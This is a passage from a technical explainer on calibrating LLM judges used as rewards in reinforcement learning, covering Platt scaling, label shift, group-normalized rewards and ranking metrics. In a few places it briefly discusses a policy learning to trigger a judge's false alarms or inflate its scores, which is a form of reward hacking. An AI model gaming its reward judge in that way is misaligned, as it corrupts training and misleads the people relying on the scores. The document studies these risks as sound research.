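| The judge's own | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The judge's, with 0.9 changed to 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The constant guess has a better ECE than the original judge but a worse Brier score. Changing 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error without changing resolution or AUC.

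ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and small samples inflate it. A perfectly calibrated bin of 16 responses scored at 0.5 will show a gap of about 0.10 on average, by chance alone. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) avoids arbitrary bins by fitting the best non-decreasing curve and computing the three parts of the Brier score from it. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses this method but cautions that the fitted curve can be optimistic on a small test set, and that the parts should be compared only within one dataset because the uncertainty part changes with the share of good responses.

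ECE and the Brier score can rank judges differently. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability that people would prefer one response over another. With Gemma-2-9B, reinforcement learning on the Brier score gave an ECE of 0.088 and a Brier score of 0.095. Temperature scaling, which only divides the untrained judge's log-odds by a constant, gave a slightly better ECE of 0.083 but a worse Brier score of 0.122. The trained judge also agreed with the majority preference in 87% of cases instead of 81%, so it had learned to discriminate better. The preferences came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing assorted personas, so the results are weaker evidence about human preferences.

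### How far off are model judges?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is right and the other subtly wrong. They obtained each judge's confidence in its choice in up to three ways. They asked for a number, they asked for the choice ten times and counted the votes, and they read the token probability of the chosen answer. The table shows four of the judges:

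| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 23% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Most judges were badly overconfident, and using token probabilities did not fix this. The accuracies are from the token-probability test, and Mistral-Nemo's is oddly low, since guessing between two answers should be right half the time. The scoring was presumably stricter than marking a single choice, perhaps requiring the right answer in both orders. That would make every judge look more overconfident than it is.

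The difficulty of the test set matters just as much. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of six judges on two benchmarks. Expected calibration error was 0.11 to 0.26 on JudgeBench and 0.01 to 0.08 on the easier RewardBench. A judge that is always very confident looks well calibrated on a test where it is nearly always right.

Radharapu and colleagues' own method is a linear probe, a simple regression that reads the judge's internal activations at the last token and predicts whether its verdict is right. On a benchmark of objectively checkable answers, the probes had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.02 and 0.08, against 0.07 to 0.21 for stated confidence. On RewardBench, the probes did worse than stated confidence for all six judges (0.07 to 0.19). Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' conservative estimates.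 The probes had been trained on harder comparisons, which the judges got wrong more often, so they probably overestimated how often the judges would be wrong.

These two studies measure confidence in a verdict, so their numbers need converting to yes-probabilities. If the verdict is "no" with a confidence of 0.9, the yes-probability is 0.1.

### Platt scaling

The standard repair is Platt scaling, which passes the judge's log-odds through a straight line:

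$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the raw yes-probability and $r$ is the calibrated one. The auditor chooses the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ that minimize the log loss on a set of responses with truth labels. This is logistic regression with the log-odds of $p$ as the only predictor. The labels used for the fit shouldn't be reused to test it.

The slope corrects over- and underconfidence. A slope below 1 pulls every log-odds toward zero, making the probabilities less extreme, and a slope above 1 does the opposite. The intercept adds the same amount to every log-odds, which moves the criterion. After the fit, a response needs raw log-odds of $-b/a$, instead of zero, to reach a calibrated probability of 0.5.

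For judges A and B on the half-good batch, the correct slope is 1 and the intercept is $c \times d'$. The intercept is −0.79 for judge A, which lowers a raw score of 0.80 to 0.65, and +0.79 for judge B, which raises the same raw score to 0.90. After the correction, both judges have a yes-rate of 78% on good responses and 22% on bad ones.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports calibration fits for two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The softmax judge, which is the ordinary kind, takes its yes-probability from the next-token probabilities. Its fit has a slope of 0.718 and an intercept of −0.799. The decision model has a newly trained output layer, and its fit has a slope of 1.036 and an intercept of −0.556. A raw yes-probability of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.197. For the softmax judge, the calibrated log-odds are $0.718 \times 2.197 - 0.799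 = 0.779$, which is a probability of 0.69. For the decision model, they are $1.036 \times 2.197 - 0.556 = 1.720$, which is a probability of 0.85.

| Raw yes-probability | Softmax judge, calibrated | Decision model, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A raw yes-probability of 0.75 from the softmax judge corresponds to a calibrated probability of 0.5. For the decision model, the corresponding raw value is 0.63. The decision model's slope is very close to 1, so its correction is almost purely a shift.

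Neither parameter changes AUC as long as the slope is positive, because the order of the scores stays the same. A high AUC is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are right.

Temperature scaling is simpler than Platt scaling, but it has a slope and no intercept, so it can't correct leniency. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any non-decreasing step function, but it needs more labels and can merge different scores into ties. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combined the scores of several judges, isotonic regression overfitted when there were few distinct scores, and Platt scaling was the most robust default.

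### Training on calibrated probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor then used both judges as rewards to train a Qwen3-1.7B policy on 5,584 competition maths problems. Training ran for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses to each. The group-relative training subtracted the group's mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

The researchers asked each judge whether the response's final answer was correct, without showing it the answer key. They asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results to reduce option-order bias. They then applied a Platt fit, made from 1,024 labelled maths responses that four other models had written, and kept it fixed throughout training. The paper presents calibration as needing "about a hundred labels", which was enough in its offline tests, but the training runs used the 1,024-label fit.

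Two further runs served as controls. One used the answer key as the reward and shows roughly the best result to expect. The other flipped a coin for each response, because Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards. All runs had the same settings. The test was MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, with four attempts at each:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
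| No training | 72.2% | |
| Coin flip | 72.8% | +0.65 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | +3.35 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | +4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | +4.75 |

The decision model trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. The gain over the coin flip was 4.0 points, far too large to be chance in the evaluation. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. Responses grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, but they grew just as much with the answer key as the reward, so the extra length is probably not padding.

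The program also checked every training response against the answer key without using the result as a reward. This gives 25,600 labelled responses per run and a rare measurement of calibration on the policy's own output:

| On the policy's own responses | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Mean reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
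| Ranked the only right answer in a group first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Both judges undervalued the policy's responses throughout. The decision model's gap stayed nearly flat for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to inflate its scores. Each judge scored responses from the policy it was training, so the two columns describe slightly different sets of responses.

The evidence that better calibration produced a better policy is weaker. The policy trained by the decision model finished 1.3 points ahead of the one trained by the softmax judge, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +3.1 ($p = 0.16$), so Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains better. The difference may be small partly because all eight responses were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the groups, which left little for a better judge to add.

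Even a clear difference wouldn't have isolated the effect of calibration, because the decision model also had the higher AUC. The study had no run with the same judge's raw probabilities, which would have shown what calibration contributes.

There are other reasons for caution. Each reward had only one training run, and scoring the same checkpoint twice gave results almost a point apart. The researchers work for the company that built the decision model. The judge was also much larger than the policy, so some of the gain may come from training a weak model on a stronger one's judgments. The training covered only mathematics.

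#### Hard problems

A second experiment used the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. Grading against an answer key often provides no signal on such problems because every response may be wrong, so the researchers added partial credit. The decision model estimated which step contained the first error, and a failed solution earned up to half a point depending on how far it got before that error.

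They checked these estimates on 800 failed solutions by restarting the policy just before and just after the flagged step. The policy reached the right answer in 13.3% of restarts from before the step and 6.9% of restarts from after it. For randomly chosen steps, the two rates were almost the same, so the flagged steps tended to contain real errors. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people marked the first error, the decision model scored 0.772, compared with 0.722 for a model trained specifically for this task.

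After 50 steps on the hard problems, the three rewards gave these results on MATH500:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Decision model, with partial credit | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 75.3% |
| Answer key, with the decision model's partial credit | 75.7% |

The decision model still improved on the untrained policy's 72.2% ($p = 0.03$). It trailed the answer key by 1.2 points, which is within the noise. One likely reason for the gap is that the judge was overconfident. It gave answers a mean probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. ECE was 0.11, equal to the difference between those two figures, so nearly all of the miscalibration was general overestimation.

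The judge was overconfident but still strict. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65% of the right answers and between 9% and 10% of the wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.7 and a strict criterion, with $c$ about +0.46. But because only 17% of the answers in the batch were right, the judge would have needed an even stricter criterion, with $c$ about +0.93, to maximize accuracy.

### When the share of good responses changes

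A probability combines the evidence in a response with the share of good responses in the batch, the base rate. Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$\text{log-odds of good} = \log\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{bad})} + \log\frac{g}{1-g}$$

If the base rate moves from $g_0$ to $g_1$ and the scores within each class keep the same distribution, only the last term changes. The correction is therefore a shift of the intercept:

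$$b_1 = b_0 + \log\frac{g_1}{1-g_1} - \log\frac{g_0}{1-g_0}$$

In the set used for the Platt fits, 36% of the responses were correct (log-odds −0.58), compared with 17% on the hard problems (log-odds −1.59). The intercept should therefore fall by about 1.0 for the hard problems. The decision model's intercept becomes −1.57, so a raw yes-probability of 0.90 is calibrated to 0.67 instead of 0.85.

The published intercepts reflect the base rate as well as response bias, so an auditor should use the same arithmetic to remove the base rate before reading an intercept as a measure of bias. At a base rate of 50%, the decision model's intercept would be about +0.02 instead of −0.556, which means nearly all of its correction was for the small share of correct answers in the set rather than for leniency. The softmax judge's intercept would be about −0.22, a mild correction for leniency.

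The correction requires that, when the share of good responses changes, the distribution of the judge's scores stays the same within the good responses and within the bad ones. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) illustrates this condition, known as label shift, with a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. The condition can easily fail with model judges, because harder problems may make wrong answers more convincing as well as more common, as the earlier comparison of weak and strong models suggests.

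Tasche (2025) points out in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that label shift leaves AUC unchanged, so a change in AUC would rule it out. The decision model's AUC was 0.877 on the maths responses used for calibration and 0.89 on the hard problems, a difference small enough to be sampling error. Similar AUCs don't prove label shift, but the size of the error is also consistent with it. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.877, and the judge is calibrated at a base rate of 36%, then its mean probability on a batch with 17% right answers would be 0.28, which matches the observed mean. The change in base rate alone seems enough to explain the overconfidence.

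On the full set of training problems, the AUC was 0.956, so the label-shift assumption fails. The change in base rate still predicts the direction of the error. The policy probably solved well over half of those problems, compared with 36% in the calibration set, and both judges' probabilities were too low. But a shift calculated from the base rate could be the wrong size, and the slope may also need to change, which requires a new fit on labelled responses.

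The correction needs the new base rate, which someone has to estimate from labels. With 100 labelled responses, of which 17 are correct, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.27. The correction also doesn't fix other errors in the judge's probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that any existing error in the log-odds stays the same size after the shift, though the error in the probability may grow or shrink.

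### Using a fit on other tasks and groups

A fit made on one kind of task may make a judge worse on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied their maths fits to four other kinds of response and measured ECE before and after:

| Task | Decision model, raw | Decision model, maths fit | Softmax judge, raw | Softmax judge, maths fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
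| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The fit improved the decision model's calibration on all four tasks and worsened the softmax judge's on all four. Code remained the worst-calibrated task, even for the decision model. Only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 before calibration were correct, perhaps because a judge that reads code without running it can miss unusual inputs that make the program fail. A new fit on 100 labelled programs reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

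*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studied the problem on a larger scale, with 13 judges, eight tasks and 1,176 transfers from one task to another. Platt scaling fitted on the original task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task. A few labels from the new task therefore seem to be more useful for calibration than many from another task. The exact rates may not apply to token probabilities, because the judges stated their confidence as a number, most of them were small, and each test had only 24 responses.

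They also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts how badly a fit will transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it nearly vanished when a different model wrote the responses. They prove that two tasks can have the same score distribution and the same accuracy while the same fit is perfectly calibrated on the first and off by 0.5 on the second. So without further assumptions, no method that uses only unlabelled responses from the new task can rule this out.

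Differences between prompts within one task cause a similar problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Platt fit can't capture these differences. It also notes that a fit can become invalid as the policy's responses change during training, which is a reason to refit.

A judge can be calibrated overall while being overconfident about long responses and underconfident about short ones. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats position bias, length bias and a judge's bias toward its own model family as miscalibration within groups. Its method adjusts the scores until they are approximately calibrated in many groups at once. An auditor can name the groups, or the method can search for patterns of error in a numerical representation of the text. Naming a group gives a stronger guarantee, because the representation may not contain the information needed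 to find the error.

Calibration by group can improve the ranking, which a single Platt fit can't do. The earlier judge that was strict with plain responses and lenient with confident ones has a $d'$ of 1.53 in each group, but its AUC over both groups together is 0.77. If the slope is right and half of each group is good, fitting a separate intercept for each tone adds 1.53 to the log-odds of plain responses and subtracts 1.53 from those of confident ones. This raises the overall AUC to 0.86, the same as for judges A and B. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* likewise reports better predictions and smaller group errors on its benchmarks, which all involve choosing between two responses.

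## Which part of the judge's bias reaches the policy

Group-relative training cancels some of a judge's leniency before it can affect the policy. How much it cancels depends on whether the leniency applies equally to the whole group and on whether the reward is the log-odds, the yes-probability or a verdict.

### Shared and response-specific bias

We can write the judge's log-odds for response $i$ in a group as a sum:

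$$L_i = e_i + b + \delta_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the evidence that the response is good. The bias $b$ is the same for every response to the prompt, and might come from lax instructions or a preference for the word "Yes". The bias $\delta_i$ belongs to one response, and might come from its confident tone. Subtracting the group's mean gives:

$$L_i - \bar L = (e_i - \bar e) + (\delta_i - \bar\delta)$$

Subtracting the group's mean log-odds removes the shared bias $b$ and the average of the response-specific bias, but the rest of the response-specific bias remains. Whether the effect of a judge's habit cancels therefore depends on the responses in the group. If a confident tone adds 1 to the log-odds and all eight responses sound confident, the bonus cancels. If only two do, those two gain 0.75 and the other six lose 0.25.

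Landesberg uses a simpler split, into a prompt's mean score and each response's deviation from it. Subtracting the mean removes the variance between prompts, which was 74% of the variance in the judge's scores in the chatbot data described earlier. That figure doesn't measure bias, because some prompts got better responses than others, and 81% of the variance in the reference labels also lay between prompts.

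Suppose a policy writes four answers to a maths problem. The judge gives the two right answers log-odds of 2 and 1, and the two wrong ones 0 and −1. A shared bias then adds 3 to all four. The table shows each reward minus the group's mean:

| Answer | Original log-odds | Log-odds reward, before and after | Probability, before | Probability, after | Verdict, before | Verdict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
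| Right | 2 | +1.5 | +0.29 | +0.04 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | +0.5 | +0.14 | +0.03 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −0.33 | −0.07 | −0.5 | 0 |

The shift changes nothing when the reward is the log-odds. When the reward is the probability, the average gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 0.42 to 0.07, because all four probabilities are close to 1, where differences in log-odds barely change the probability. When the reward is a yes-or-no verdict cut at 0.5, the judge accepts all four answers, so they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group.

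Now suppose the 3 goes only to the wrong answer that had log-odds of 0:

| Answer | Log-odds | Log-odds reward | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the bias | 3 | +1.75 | +0.24 | +0.25 |
| Right | 2 | +0.75 | +0.17 | +0.25 |
| Right | 1 | −0.25 | +0.02 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | −1 | −2.25 | −0.44 | −0.75 |

The biased wrong answer now ranks first. The log-odds reward, which removed the shared bias completely, does the most harm here because it makes one of the right answers less likely. The verdict limits the harm because it can't give the wrong answer a higher reward than the right ones.

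### What dividing by the standard deviation restores

The standard form of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, points out that the resulting advantage doesn't change if we multiply every reward in the group by the same positive number and add a constant. Platt scaling does this to the log-odds. A single Platt fit therefore doesn't affect training when the reward is the log-odds and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but it does when the reward is the probability.

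In the example with the shared shift, division restores most of what the probability reward lost:

| Answer | Probability, before the shift | Probability, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.23 | +0.94 |
| Right | +0.59 | +0.68 |
| Wrong | −0.41 | +0.01 |
| Wrong | −1.41 | −1.63 |

The average gap between right and wrong answers is 1.62 after the shift, compared with 1.82 before it, but the update no longer makes the better of the two wrong answers less likely. Division can't help the verdict reward, because its four values are identical and there are no differences to enlarge. It also can't remove a response-specific bias, because it keeps the order of the responses.

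Division also enlarges differences that are only noise, and there is little direct evidence on whether its benefits outweigh this. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, with an exact checker as the reward. In two attempts, the version without division beat the standard run by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points, which is no more than the attempts differed from each other.

### The argument in RLBFF

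Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained Qwen3-32B with a judge's log-odds as the reward, make a version of this argument in an appendix. About 65% of the labels in their judge's training data were "yes", which could have made the judge too likely to answer yes. They reason that the log-odds is roughly linear in the probability when the probability is not close to 0 or 1, so a bias toward yes should add about the same amount to every reward. GRPO's normalization should then approximately cancel the bias, as long as the label imbalance is not severe.

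The argument is stronger than they make it for that bias. By Bayes' rule, a change in the share of good responses adds the same constant to every log-odds, as shown in the section on calibration, and this constant cancels exactly, however large it is. Their caveat applies instead to a bias that adds a constant to the probability. Adding 0.05 to every yes-probability raises the log-odds by 0.20 for a response at 0.50 and by 0.75 for one at 0.90, so the higher-scoring response gains an advantage.

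Their experiments don't test the cancellation. They retrained a version of the judge on data with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" for each principle. Its score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 on one benchmark and stayed at 76.3 on another. The balanced set was less than half the size, which could explain the drop. Both benchmarks also compare responses to the same prompt, so a shared bias would cancel there too.

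A toy simulation in the same appendix measures something else. Wang and colleagues drew 16 yes-probabilities at random, computed the normalized rewards, and repeated this 10,000 times to see which responses have the most influence on the policy:

| Reward | Weight of a response with $p$ below 0.01 | Weight with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3.38 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 1.88 | 0.83 |
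| Verdict sampled with probability $p$ | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The average weight is 1, and the weights near $p = 1$ are almost the same as those near 0. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the judge's most confident scores get the most weight. This helps if the judge is right when it is confident. But if a response-specific bias pushes a bad response's score close to 1, the log-odds reward gives that error more than three times the average weight.

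The cancellation can also fail because the software returned probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens. If "Yes" or "No" was missing from the list, the team set the reward to −50. A response would therefore get the lowest possible reward if the judge put so much probability on "Yes" that "No" dropped out of the list. Suppose the rewards in a group of four are 3, 2, 1 and −50. After normalization, the top three have advantages of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.53, which barely separate the best response from the third best. A large shared shift toward yes could cause this, even though the shift would cancel if the software returned the true log-odds.

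### Verdicts and Youden's J

A verdict has no log-odds to shift, but a similar calculation shows how its errors affect learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a policy that writes a good response with probability $g$ and a bad one otherwise. The judge says yes to good responses at the hit rate $H$ and to bad ones at the false-alarm rate $F$. Its errors are random and depend only on whether the response is good or bad.

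The mean reward is $q = gH + (1-g)F$. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of response gives:

$$H - q = (1-g)(H - F) = (1-g)J \qquad F - q = -g(H-F) = -gJ$$

The gap between a good and a bad response is therefore $J$, or $J/\sigma$ after dividing by the standard deviation of the verdicts, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

To see how fast the policy learns, let $\theta$ be its log-odds of writing a good response. A small increase in $\theta$ raises the log-probability of a good response by $1-g$ times as much and lowers that of a bad one by $g$ times as much. Weighting these by how often each response occurs and by its advantage, the expected push on $\theta$ is

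$$g(1-g)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

A change in $\theta$ changes $g$ by $g(1-g)$ times as much, so with a learning rate of $\eta$:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \eta\,[g(1-g)]^2\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Everything on the right is positive except possibly $J$. The share of good responses rises toward 1 if $J$ is positive and only drifts if $J$ is zero. If $J$ is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", because as long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

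They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Unit tests gave the true verdict, and the researchers then flipped some verdicts at random. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 steps with eight responses per prompt. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems:

| $H$ | $F$ | $J$ | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
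| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicts. The collapse in the last row was larger than expected, since the formula predicts a slow decline. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer responses that hit the length limit. The training software gives those a reward of zero, which would add misses and push $J$ down further.

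The runs are weaker evidence for "rate, not fate". Training stopped after two passes through the data, so we don't know whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The theory also changes if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and its accuracy there is lower when $J$ is lower. Rad and colleagues turned this penalty off in their experiments.

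#### Why false alarms cost more than misses

Two of the conditions had a $J$ of 0.3, but the policy gained 3.2 points when all errors were misses and only 1.8 when all were false alarms. The standard deviation in the formula can explain this. If the policy solves 12.8% of problems, a judge that makes only misses outputs yes for about 4% of responses, so $\sigma$ is 0.19 and $J/\sigma$ is 1.56. A judge that makes only false alarms outputs yes for 74%, so $\sigma$ is 0.44 and $J/\sigma$ is 0.68. The first judge's yeses are always correct, and because they are rare, normalization gives them a large weight.

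The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts that the condition with a $J$ of 0.7 would start at the same speed as the one with only misses, but the condition with a $J$ of 0.7 gained nearly twice as much. One reason is that the formula ignores groups in which all the verdicts are the same. If every problem had the same 12.8% chance of a correct program, a judge whose only errors are misses would reject all eight programs in 73% of groups, compared with 6% for the judge with a $J$ of 0.7.

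Under Rad and colleagues' formula, false alarms do more harm than misses only while most responses are bad. If 90% of responses are good, $J/\sigma$ is 0.68 with only misses and 1.76 with only false alarms, so misses do more harm. Rad and colleagues nevertheless conclude that false alarms are especially dangerous, and they cite their analysis of late training as support. But in that analysis, misses slow the decline in bad responses. The share of bad responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the judge makes no misses, and only $1/t$ if it makes some.

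Judges A and B, which have the same $J$, also show this reversal. When half of the responses are good, the formula gives them equal speeds. When 20% are good, $J/\sigma$ is 1.25 for the strict judge B and 1.00 for the lenient judge A, and when 80% are good, the values swap. On this account, a strict judge is better for hard problems and a lenient one for easy problems. This conclusion holds only for random errors, but a policy can learn to trigger some false alarms, as the next section describes.

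#### A drifting criterion

If a judge becomes more lenient during training, learning from its verdicts slows down even if its discrimination stays the same. The rows below all have the $d'$ of judges A and B, 1.53, and a batch in which half of the responses are good:

| $c$ | $J$ | $J/\sigma$ compared with a neutral judge | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 100% | 1% |
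| −0.51 (judge A) | 0.50 | 94% | 3% |
| −1.00 | 0.37 | 80% | 13% |
| −1.50 | 0.22 | 60% | 35% |

$J$ falls because the threshold moves away from the region where good and bad responses differ most. Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets this, since verdicts vary less when nearly all of them are yes. If the program only subtracts the mean, learning speed is proportional to $J$, and the policy learns from the most lenient judge at 40% of the speed it would with a neutral one. In both cases, the policy learns nothing from groups with identical verdicts, which make up over a third of groups in the last row.

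A log-odds reward avoids the problem if the judge's drift is the same for every response to a prompt. Such drift can slow or stop learning from verdicts but may do no harm to a policy trained on the same judge's log-odds.

#### Errors that responses share

Rad and colleagues flipped each verdict independently, but real errors cluster by prompt. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors that rule-based checkers made on responses to the same prompt. By Xin's calculation, the errors in a group of eight carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Clustering was stronger for answers that can be written in several ways, such as fractions and intervals, though some of it may reflect prompt difficulty.

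When a checker wrongly rejects all eight responses, the group gives no signal, which wastes computation but doesn't mislead the policy. Xin also compared four checker settings on the same responses. In at most 0.83% of groups, the settings disagreed about whether some response was above or below average.

Plesner's experiments, which Gupta and Joshi survey, also suggest that errors shared by a whole group do less harm than individual ones. Flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that when all eight responses in a group are wrong, flipping every verdict still gives them identical rewards, so the policy learns nothing from them. If individual verdicts are flipped at a 10% rate instead, there is a 57% chance that at least one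 wrong response gets a yes, and training then makes that response more likely.

$J$ doesn't predict every outcome. Gupta and Joshi also describe a run by Lv in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped. $J$ was 0.4, so the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% accuracy with 40% of the verdicts flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped.

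### Ranking within a prompt

Pooling responses from many prompts can make $J$ greatly overstate how useful a judge is for training. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 90% good responses, and half are hard, with 10%. A judge that outputs yes for every response to an easy prompt and no for every response to a hard one has a pooled hit rate of 0.90, a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a $J$ of 0.80. But its $J$ within each prompt is zero, so a policy would learn nothing from this judge.

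AUC has the same problem. Take two prompts with eight responses each. The easy prompt has seven right responses and one wrong one, and the hard prompt has the reverse. Two judges give these yes-probabilities:

| | Easy prompt, right (7) | Easy prompt, wrong (1) | Hard prompt, right (1) | Hard prompt, wrong (7) | Pooled AUC | AUC within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that recognizes easy prompts | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0 |
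| Judge that recognizes right answers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1 |

The judge in the top row scores the right response higher in 49 of the 64 comparisons between a right and a wrong response, all of them between a right answer to the easy prompt and a wrong answer to the hard one. Within each group, it ranks every wrong response above every right one, so training on its scores would make the policy worse. The judge in the bottom row looks worse than chance because it has a large shared bias, which makes it strict on the easy prompt and lenient on the hard one. That bias cancels in training, and the judge ranks both groups perfectly.

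The problem grows with the number of prompts in the test set. With 200 prompts that have the same mix of responses, only one in 200 of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC contains two responses to the same prompt. The rest compare responses to different prompts, which group-relative training never does.

The auditor computes the within-prompt AUC by taking the AUC of each group that has both good and bad responses, then averaging. The distribution of these AUCs is useful too. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives summary figures for a reward model, using a checker's verdicts as the truth labels. The mean AUC was 0.79 and the median 0.92, and about 80% of groups were above 0.7. Given these figures, the remaining fifth must average about 0.6 at most, and the reward model probably ranked the responses in some of those groups backwards. Some of this spread is chance, because an AUC from a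 handful of responses is very noisy.

A judge can have a high pooled AUC and still rank answers within a group only moderately well. Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model had a pooled AUC of 0.956, but it ranked the only right answer among eight first 59% of the time. That rate would have been about 80% if its scores for right and wrong answers had followed bell curves of equal width.

Coarse scores make the ranking worse. The judge in Landesberg's study wrote marks from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied. Landesberg then showed the judge both responses at once and asked which was better. In a test on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge's choices achieved 61% of a perfect judge's gain over random choice, up from 21%. Where the marks had tied but the reference labels ranked one response higher, the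 direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time when it chose a response. The judge could therefore distinguish many responses to which it had given the same mark. A yes-probability has a much finer scale, so ties should be less of a problem unless the scores cluster near 0 or 1.

### The ROC curve near zero false alarms

AUC gives equal weight to every good–bad pair, but a policy that trains for long enough will mostly write responses that score near the top of the judge's range. The outcome then depends on which responses the judge scores that highly. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this for choosing among finished responses, and then connects it to training.

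They study two methods. Rejection sampling draws responses to a prompt until one scores above a threshold. Best-of-$N$ draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For rejection sampling, the chance that the accepted response is good is

$$\frac{gH}{gH + (1-g)F}$$

As the threshold rises, $H$ and $F$ both shrink toward zero, and only their ratio matters. At the limit, that ratio is the slope $m$ of the ROC curve at its bottom left corner, so accuracy approaches

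$$\frac{g\,m}{g\,m + (1-g)}$$

Best-of-$N$ approaches the same limit as $N$ grows. If some good responses score higher than every bad one, the limit is 1. With only two samples, best-of-$N$ depends on the whole curve, and its gain over a single sample is $g(1-g)(2\,\text{AUC} - 1)$. Dorner and colleagues prove that results with few samples can't generally predict results with many, because the two depend on different parts of the curve.

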